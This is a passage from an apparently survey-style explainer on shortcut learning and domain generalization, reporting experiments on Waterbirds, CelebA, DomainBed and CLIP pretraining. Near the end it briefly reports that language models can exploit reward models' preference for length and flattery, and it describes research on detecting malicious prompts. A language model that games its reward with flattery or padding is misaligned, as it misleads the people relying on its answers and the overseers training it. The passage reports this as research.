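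Adversarial training did harm because it blurred the boundaries between classes as well as those between domains. A simple classifier could tell colour from grey images 82% of the time, even when it used features from a network trained only on colour images. Features useful for recognizing objects apparently also carry information about the domain, so removing that information makes recognition worse.

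Joint prediction uses a separate output for each of the 20 combinations. It then divides each predicted probability by how common the combination was in training:

$$P_{\text{test}}(y,d\mid x)\ \propto\ \frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,d\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,d)}$$

Domain-independent training, the most accurate method, uses one featurizer with two classifiers, one for each domain. Each training image updates only the classifier for its own domain. At test time, the network adds the two classifiers' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

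Adding the two classifiers' scores cancels the influence of the class proportions. Suppose class A is 19 times as common as class B among colour images, and B is 19 times as common as A among grey ones. This gives A an advantage of ln 19 = 2.9 in the colour classifier and B the same advantage in the grey classifier. If a colour image of B has visible features that favour B by 1.5 in both classifiers, the colour classifier alone would choose A, by 2.9 − 1.5 = 1.4. The grey classifier favours B by 2.9 + 1.5 = 4.4, so the sum favours B by 3.0.

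Neither correction applies straightforwardly when each class comes from only one domain. If a class never occurs in a domain, the formula for joint prediction divides by zero. In domain-independent training, the advantage of the classes that occur in a domain would have no natural limit. Whether the two domains' advantages cancelled out would depend on factors such as how long each classifier trained.

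Wang and colleagues also tested their method on CelebA, where many facial attributes are more common in one gender. They measured mean average precision, a score for how well a network ranks images with an attribute above those without it, and weighted it to balance the genders. Domain-independent training raised the score from 74.7% to 76.3%, while adversarial training lowered it to 71.9%. Oversampling scored highest, at 77.6%, although it had done worse than ordinary training in another test, where the two domains looked very different and the network overfitted the few repeated images.

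### Fine-tuning on only some of the classes

A developer may also start with a model that already recognizes all the classes and fine-tune it on target data that cover only some of them. In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on OfficeHome, with 30 classes present in the target data and 35 missing. They assumed the original training data were no longer available. The table shows the average over six pairs of domains.

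| Model | All classes | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.5% | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the classifier frozen | 64.3% | 43.4% |
| All of Tu and colleagues' remedies together | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Fine-tuning on all 65 classes | 84.1% | 84.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse overall than no fine-tuning. Freezing the classifier, so that only the features could change, recovered about half of the performance lost on the missing classes. Tu and colleagues added one penalty for changing the original model's relative scores for the missing classes and another to keep the features varied.

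In each training round, they also trained several copies of the model on the target data, each without a few randomly chosen classes, and averaged the resulting changes. Each copy becomes biased towards a different set of classes. Averaging partly cancels these biases but keeps the adjustment to the new style, which all the copies share. Together, the remedies kept accuracy on the missing classes at its original level and improved it on the others. Accuracy on the missing classes remained well below the 84.5% that training on target examples of them would have given.

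The error can be dangerous. In one of their tests, they took six pairs of similar-looking fungi, one toxic and one harmless in each pair, and fine-tuned a model only on the harmless ones. The share of toxic fungi that the model classified as harmless rose from 46.7% to 96.7%. With their remedies, it was still 83.3%.

### Are the features or the scores at fault?

If a network still has good features for the missing classes, a developer may be able to repair it without new data. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) reports that fine-tuning often improves these features, and that accuracy falls mainly because the missing classes' scores are on a lower scale than those of the other classes. A simple correction to the scores can restore much of the lost accuracy.

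For example, suppose the correct class is missing from the fine-tuning data and has a score of 4, the other missing classes score at most 2, and the highest-scoring class in the fine-tuning data has 6. Adding 3 to the scores of all the missing classes makes the correct class win with 7. Adding too much makes the model misclassify images of classes in the fine-tuning data, so the number has to be chosen carefully. This finding concerns pretrained models and may not apply to networks that learn both domains at once, such as those Banatt and colleagues trained.

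In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on photographs and several other image domains together. They then tested the models on sketches of 15 classes that the models had seen in other styles but never as sketches.

| Sketches in the training data | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
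|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| The 330 other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Only classes that are not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| The 330 other classes and the 15 test classes | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of the 330 other classes did not help, and may have done slight harm. But training on sketches did help when the model could not give the sketched classes as answers, raising accuracy by almost seven points. This supports what Kempf and colleagues suspected, that a model learns to assume every sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen as sketches. They found the same weakness in ordinary image classifiers.

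The harm here was far smaller than in Banatt and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the models saw all the classes in several other domains. Adding the 330 classes no longer hurt when the collection of captioned images was larger and already contained many sketches, as long as the other kinds of image were also present.

Sometimes the features themselves seem to be the problem. On quickdraw images, which are simple doodles, a model correctly classified 50.7% of images from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's intermediate layers processed doodles more separately from other images, even after they changed the captions to make the final features more similar. As a result, what the model had learned about a class from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognize a doodle of that class.

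## What can be done when group labels are missing or few?

GroupDRO and group balancing work well against a known shortcut, but someone has to label the training images that contain it. A developer without these labels can try to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. It may also be enough to label a small set of images and retrain only the network's last layer on them. Developers can also edit the images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

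### Inferring groups from a first model's mistakes

InterpoLL treats a weak model's mistakes as the minority examples, where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the same idea without blending examples:

1. Train a first model with ERM, but stop before it memorizes the exceptions.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model in which each of these examples counts several times.

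Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts from an ERM model. It searches for the split of the training data into two groups that gives this model the highest IRM penalty, then trains a new model on these groups with a method such as IRM or GroupDRO. For the best classifier that uses only colour on the pooled Colored MNIST data, the squared derivatives in this penalty sum to 0.015 when the groups are the original training domains. The sum rises to its maximum of 2.24 when one group contains all the images whose colour matches the label and the other contains the rest. EIIL should therefore find groups that reveal the shortcut much more clearly than the original domains do.

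XRM trains two networks on separate random halves of the data. During training, it replaces some of each network's labels with the other network's confident mistakes, which strengthens both networks' reliance on the shortcut. After training, it assigns each example to a group according to whether the network that did not train on it classifies it correctly, so examples that contradict the shortcut aren't missed because a network memorized them. GroupDRO can then use the inferred groups.

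Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer the groups from the network they are training instead of a separate first model:

1. Train the network with ERM for a few passes, using a classifier that compares an image's features $\phi(x)$ with the average features $\mu$ of each class.
2. Compute a margin for every training image, where $y$ is its class and $y'$ the other class:

$$s=\cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{y'})$$

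3. Split the training data at the median margin. Images with low margins look untypical of their class.
4. Continue training with the penalties of IRM and V-REx on the two halves, and save several versions of the network along the way.
5. Retrain the last layer of each saved version on validation images with group labels, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

The split in step 3 is coarse. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a bird on the unusual background, so even with a perfect ranking they would make up 10% of the low-margin half.

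ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, but the inferred groups seem to contribute little to this. In a comparison over three runs, networks trained with the penalties scored 78.9% before the last layer was retrained, and networks trained without them scored 73.0%. After retraining, the scores were 90.3% and 90.7%, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore comes from retraining the last layer, a step that uses group labels.

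### When the first model misses the shortcut

Methods that rely on a first model's errors assume that this model has learned the shortcut. Suppose the first model on Colored MNIST follows shape instead of colour. Its errors are then the 25% of images whose shape contradicts the noisy label. If JTT counts each of them three times, shape agrees with the label in only half of the reweighted data, while colour still agrees in 85%. The second model would then learn the colour shortcut.

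Something similar may have happened in medical data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested methods on GRACE, a registry of patients hospitalized with acute heart disease. ERM had 95.1% average accuracy and 93.3% worst-group accuracy, so its mistakes gave little sign that a strong shortcut was hurting any of the known groups. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 67.2% with JTT and to 52.7% with automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples where the first model has a high loss.

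This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows which cues the first model used. Poor tuning explains part of the damage. When Gourabathina and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings, JTT reached 90.2% and AFR 87.6%, but both still did worse than ERM.

Every method must make some assumption of this kind. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that shortcuts cannot, in general, be identified from inputs and class labels alone. Two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which cue is stable.

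### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels for only a small part of the data:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Freeze the featurizer.
3. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on, with the same number from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to their features.

In the published results that Wang and colleagues collected, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and 41 points higher on CelebA. DFR keeps ERM's features and retrains only the last layer, so on Waterbirds ERM must already have learned enough about the birds themselves, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

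Step 3 should use images that the network was not trained on. Wang and colleagues fitted the last layer on ProME's features, using balanced sets from either the training or the validation data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. The difference was less than two points on CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds.

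DFR can't supply features that the network never learned. Alavi tested last-layer retraining on images edited to randomize their shortcuts. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on a version of Waterbirds, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, last-layer retraining reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network. The cat and dog images contained four artificial shortcuts, each stronger than the animal, so the lack of pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

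### Swapping backgrounds

If the developer knows that the shortcut is in the background, editing the images can break the correlation directly. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this in four steps:

1. Mark which patches show the object in a few hundred images, and train a small network to find the object in all the others. For Waterbirds, 287 marked images were enough.
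2. Cut out each object and fill the hole in the background with an image generator.
3. For each training example, pick a class at random, take a background from an image of that class, and paste the object onto it.
4. Train the classifier on the new images, with the object's class as the label.

Step 3 needs no background labels. Since nearly all birds in the training set are on their usual background, picking the class at random gives a land background about half the time, regardless of which bird is placed on it.

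Roder and Schweighofer also removed all training images with unusual backgrounds, so each class appeared on only one kind of background. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The method in the second-to-last row needs an exact outline of the bird in every training image.

| Method | All groups in training | No unusual backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with MixUp, CutMix and colour changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
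| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier editing method with exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

When the data contained no examples that broke the shortcut, GroupDRO, DFR and the combination with MixUp and CutMix all did worse than plain ERM. Background swapping lost little performance because it creates the missing combinations of foreground and background itself.

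The quality of the filled-in background matters fairly little. Filling the hole with the image's average colour instead of generated scenery lowered the score by only about two points. Marking too few patches as part of the bird did much more harm.

### Group labels in training and in validation

Researchers often describe a method as free of group labels when it uses none in training, even if they choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The next table separates the use of group labels in training from their use in validation. Its last two rows come from Gourabathina and colleagues. Wang and colleagues collected the other results from published work, except for the ProME result, which is their own.

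| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | All examples | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | None | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | None | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| AFR | None | To choose settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| JTT | None | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
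| EIIL | None | To choose settings | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| ERM | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| JTT, new runs | None | None | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| MARLA | None | None | 90.1% | 82.8% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy is 15 points lower on Waterbirds and 33 points lower on CelebA when the validation data has no group labels. Its CelebA accuracy without these labels is below the 57.6% that ERM reached in the same experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues. The missing labels may not account for all of this loss, since the higher JTT figures are from another paper. Alavi got only 49.8% from JTT on CelebA with group labels.

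XRM and MARLA can do well without any group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues developed MARLA, which gives more weight to examples whose true class the ERM model assigns a low probability. It finds the few directions in feature space along which these examples vary most, and corrects the ERM model's output scores only along those directions. They chose its settings by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels.

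A developer may also know only some of the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues simulated this on CivilComments by revealing one identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy over all identities was then 63% to 67%, compared with a published result of 70.0% when all groups are known.

### Correction methods with true and estimated group labels

Waterbirds and CelebA have more labelled examples that contradict the shortcut than many developers have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and in at least one class the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images.

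They first trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct it, once with the true group labels and once with labels estimated by Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy maps how much each part of an image contributed to the network's prediction, then clusters similar maps. A person decides which clusters indicate the shortcut.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups for the five of nine dataset versions where SpRAy gave usable labels. In Squares, background brightness is a shortcut for the brightness of a small square. In the "one class" versions, the shortcut is tied to only one of the two classes. The last dataset, of ovarian follicles, is larger and has a milder natural shortcut, follicle size.

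| Dataset | Before correction | DFR, true labels | DFR, estimated labels | GroupDRO, true labels | GroupDRO, estimated labels | CFKD, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 94.5% |
| Squares, one class | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 91.5% |
| CelebA, smiling, with watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17, one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
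| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 83.9% |

On average, DFR gained about six points with true labels and two with estimated ones, while GroupDRO gained about seven with either. The estimates were nearly perfect for Squares, but SpRAy labelled 30 faces as non-smiling with a bold watermark when the data contained only ten, and only 20% of the 30 were correct. On another version of Camelyon17, the clusters were based on a black bar in some images instead of the colour difference between hospitals. On the CelebA hair-colour task, they were often based on the background, not gender.

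Scores were low even with true labels, so labels were not the only problem. DFR had to reuse training images, nearly all of which the network already classified correctly, leaving few errors to correct. Delzer and Bender also applied GroupDRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. With two validation images per minority group, each group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of model depends largely on luck.

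Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the most successful method, uses a generator to change each image slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If the generator has only made a watermark bolder, the teacher keeps the old label, and the edited image is added to the training set.

CFKD uses no group labels, but its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD. CFKD brought no improvement on the version of Camelyon17 in the table.

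### The Whac-a-Mole problem

Images often contain several shortcuts, and a developer may know about only one. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues described a Whac-a-Mole problem, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another. They used UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object are linked to the type of car. In Alavi's experiments on UrbanCars, JTT removed the accuracy gap caused by unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

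Alavi offers an explanation in which the model gives the remaining shortcut no extra weight. In a simple linear model, a cue that agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of cases has a strength of $\ln(\rho/(1-\rho))$. The model predicts correctly when the cues that point to the right class have a greater combined strength than those that point to the wrong one.

Suppose the bird agrees with the label 85% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their strengths are about 1.7, 2.9 and 2.2. The table gives the totals for images in which the bird points to the right class. "Removed" means training used edited images in which the cue was random.

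| Background | Watermark | Nothing removed | Watermark removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 1.0 | −1.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 2.5 | 4.7 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

Removing the watermark causes errors on images with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, because the background's weight hasn't changed and the watermark no longer offsets it. The worst group still improves, from −3.4 to −1.2. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy. A developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the model classifies all these groups correctly once the bird outweighs the shortcuts that remain.

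Experiments with Waterbirds images and added watermarks followed the same pattern. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, to 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

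The theory was less exact for the cats and dogs. Almost all of the clear changes in accuracy went in the predicted direction. But groups with no misleading shortcuts left lost an average of 8.5 points of accuracy when more shortcuts were removed, although the theory predicts no change. In these images, the network had misread the animal itself, and the helpful shortcuts had corrected the prediction.

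### Faulty edits and imperfect validators

Automatic edits can also change the object that determines the class. A validator, such as a model that compares the image before and after, is meant to reject these edits. If it accepts a landbird that has turned into a waterbird, training teaches the network that the bird itself is unreliable. Alavi calculates the largest share of faulty edits at which all groups still come out right:

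$$\delta^{*}=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

Here $p$ is how often the bird agrees with the label, $R$ is the total strength of the shortcuts that remain, and $\sigma$ again turns a logit into a probability. If the bird almost always agrees with the label and only the watermark remains, $\delta^*$ is 1 − 0.9 = 10%. With no shortcuts left, $\delta^*$ is 50%.

These limits were too high for the Waterbirds experiment, because only 21% of the images showed the rarer class. Alavi later derived a correction for this imbalance, which lowers the limits to 3% and 21%. With the watermark shortcut still present, 5% faulty edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

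Alavi's method, PEEL, therefore audits a sample of the accepted edits. It tests which kinds of edit change the network's output more than irrelevant edits do, discards any kind that fails the audit, and retrains on the rest. With exact edits, PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% on ordinary Waterbirds. On the watermarked version, skipping the audit lowered the result from 98.2% to 85.6%.

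Edits made by an image generator worked much less well. A version of PEEL that also proposes the edits reached 80.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 74.1% for ERM and 92.2% for DFR. On CelebA it reached 42.8%, slightly below ERM. The generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Pasting objects onto backgrounds from other training images avoids this problem, but the developer has to know beforehand that the background is the shortcut.

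## Do large pretrained models make these methods unnecessary?

Large pretrained models have raised scores on the standard benchmarks far more than any of the seven methods has. CLIP, for example, learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It can then classify a new image without further training by choosing the class whose description matches it best, which is called zero-shot classification. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports that a zero-shot CLIP model averaged 71.5% on DomainBed's five datasets of real images. ERM with a ResNet-50 averaged 63.3% in the original comparison.

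But the web is full of sketches, paintings and clip art, so a model may score well on sketches only because it has already trained on many of them.

### CLIP trained only on photographs

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing the other styles from CLIP's training data. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, and sorted it in four steps:

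1. They removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of real objects, while renditions such as drawings and paintings simplify it.
3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so high that 98% of the images accepted for a category really belonged to it.
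4. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they set the remaining 64% aside as ambiguous.

They also cleaned the test sets, which included some images from other domains. Of 1,000 images they checked from DomainNet's "real" domain, 111 were renditions.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

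| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. The ratio of their accuracies stayed at about 0.4 on most rendition test sets as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP models trained only on natural images did little better on renditions than ImageNet-trained ResNets with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

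An earlier 2023 study had seemed to show the opposite. It removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their classifiers to the reduced dataset, they found at least 11 million renditions, so CLIP had still been trained on many images from the same domain as the test images.

One weakness is that nobody checked whether the natural images and the renditions show the same objects. If some objects appear online mostly as drawings, removing the drawings also removes most examples of those objects. Missing objects probably explain little of the loss, because the model trained only on natural images recognized objects in natural test images as well as the other models did.

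### What pretraining explains on DomainBed

Teterwak and colleagues looked at what happens when a developer fine-tunes CLIP on several training domains and tests it on another. They wanted to predict which test images the fine-tuned model would get right. For each image $x$ they took a description $t$ of its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog", and measured how well the original CLIP model matched the two:

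$$\text{alignment}(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ turns images into lists of numbers and $g$ does the same for text. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for images with the lowest alignment and nearly perfect for those with the highest. Alignment predicted accuracy much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image.

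They then divided the test images at an alignment of 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. The table shows accuracy averaged over five datasets. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to the original CLIP model, partly by averaging the old and new weights.

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
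|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse on both kinds of image, and aligning the domains with CORAL did not help. The choice of method still matters, since CLIPood beat ERM by 10 points on poorly aligned images. But CLIPood's advantage comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining rather than from comparing the training domains.

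Unmodified CLIP's low accuracy on poorly aligned images is partly due to the test's design, because the alignment score measures how well CLIP matches an image to its class. The small gain from fine-tuning on labelled images from other domains is more informative. Some poorly aligned images are also harder for any model, often because the object is small. Even when training included the target domain, accuracy was 15 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. CLIPood's accuracy was 28 points lower.

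The gap was largest on TerraIncognita's poorly aligned images, where CLIPood scored 19.9% and a network that had also trained on the target location scored 83.2%.

### Pretraining on ImageNet

Test-domain information can also come from much smaller pretraining datasets. Most networks in DomainBed start from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged.

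When the PACS test domain was photographs, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for full fine-tuning. When the test domain was sketches, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, and full fine-tuning gave 77.1%. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer averaged 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for full fine-tuning. So when the test images resemble ImageNet, a high score may depend little on the training domains.

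Yu and colleagues therefore recommend starting from self-supervised weights, which a network learns from images without class labels. With these weights, full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on OfficeHome, 57.3% to 43.4%. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that self-supervised features separate the classes less well before fine-tuning.

They then compared ten methods again. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++, a larger dataset related to NICO. The new tests held out two domains at a time instead of one on DomainNet and NICO++, so accuracies are comparable only within a column.

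| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Vision transformer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Inter-domain mixup | 69.6% | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| GroupDRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

SWAD came first in every comparison, and RSC moved from seventh place to second in both new ones. RSC's lead over ERM was 2.2 points with the ResNet but only 0.2 with the transformer. IRM and GroupDRO stayed behind ERM in all three columns, so leakage from ImageNet labels can't be the main reason for their poor results in DomainBed.

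### CLIP on 33 datasets

The DomainBed datasets cover only a few kinds of domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. It scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by combining how unusual its images were with how unusual its class names were.

The fine-tuned model did worse as the distance increased, with a correlation of −0.756. On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. Much of this effect seems to come from new classes rather than new kinds of image, because the correlation was −0.608 with the score for class names alone and only −0.099 with the score for images alone. The experiment therefore tests a broader problem than domain generalization, in which the classes usually stay the same.

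Son and colleagues also found that DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that removing domain information from all of CLIP's features destroys useful knowledge from pretraining.

An alternative called CLIP-DCA gives the image encoder a second output that describes the style of an image, and trains it on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. A penalty then discourages the class output from varying together with the style output. The shared features can still contain information about the domain, but the classification should not depend on it.

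To imitate domains absent from CLIP's training data, the researchers first trained CLIP until its features for DomainNet images resembled those for random noise. They then fine-tuned this model on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the 33 datasets was 45.5% before fine-tuning, 43.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 42.5% with DANN and 48.6% with CLIP-DCA.

However, the forgetting was not very selective. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%. The results after forgetting may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model, not just the removal of certain domains.

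### When coverage is enough

A developer may not care whether a model generalizes to sketches or was simply pretrained on many of them. If the images it is used on resemble the pretraining data, the model works either way.

The experiments with LAION support this view. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so they had learned something from the photographs that was useful for both. In tests by Teterwak and colleagues, the best method scored 91.4% on the well-aligned images of OfficeHome, compared with 88.5% for training that included the target domain. A large pretrained model may be all a shop needs to sort ordinary product pictures.

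The pretraining data has to include the right combinations of class and style, though. Kempf and colleagues found that seeing sketches of other classes did not help CLIP recognize sketches of a class it had never seen sketched.

Pretraining also mainly addresses diversity shift. A model that has seen every style of drawing can still associate cows with pasture if most of the cows in its training images stand on grass. More data with the same correlation would not correct this.

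Finally, some data are rare on the web. Yu and colleagues point to medicine, where cost and privacy make it hard to collect enough varied examples. Teterwak and colleagues expect that pretrained models will always fail on some specialized data, and conclude that better fine-tuning methods are still worth developing.

### Shortcuts in language models

Language models are trained on far more text than any labelled dataset contains, but models built on them still learn shortcuts, as the tests of InterpoLL showed. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, learn them too. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists answer length and flattery among the cues that reward models wrongly score as quality. A language model can then get a high score by giving a longer answer instead of a better one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026)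 also aims to reduce reward models' reliance on length and style.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) directly tests several domain generalization methods on the task of telling malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.910 on held-out datasets, no better than the 8-billion-parameter model.

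Fomin then tried seven remedies. The last one in the table used a different language model, Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| DANN, with each dataset as a domain | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
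| Balancing the categories of malicious prompt | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Switching off features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

These changes are in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so they are not directly comparable. But the gaps in accuracy were often large too, ranging from 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with an official test set. DANN's average gain was small, but its effect varied widely across datasets. It improved accuracy by 13 points on one and reduced it by 9 on another. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately and does not rule out that better settings exist.

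Fomin's explanation is that the information about the dataset overlaps with the information the classifier needs. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, so its weights define a direction in activation space. A second linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that this second classifier relied on most.

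Removing these 16 directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. With these directions removed, accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34 on another. If they had carried only information about the dataset, removing them should have helped or made no difference. They also contained 9.2% of the first classifier's weights, compared with about 0.4% (16/4,096) for 16 random directions. A method that hides which dataset a prompt came from therefore also removes some of what the classifier needs to recognize malicious prompts.

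This is evidence of an overlap, but it doesn't prove that the overlap causes the gap. Fomin also switched off 14 features of Llama-3.1-8B that looked like shortcuts, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 points.

The composition of the data probably makes the problem worse. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. On these 11, a model can give the right answer just by recognizing the source, much as colour narrows down the digit when each digit comes in only one colour. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

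Fomin did not test CDANN, IRM or GroupDRO. CDANN might suit these data better than DANN, because it would compare malicious prompts only with other malicious prompts, and both classes occur in many datasets.

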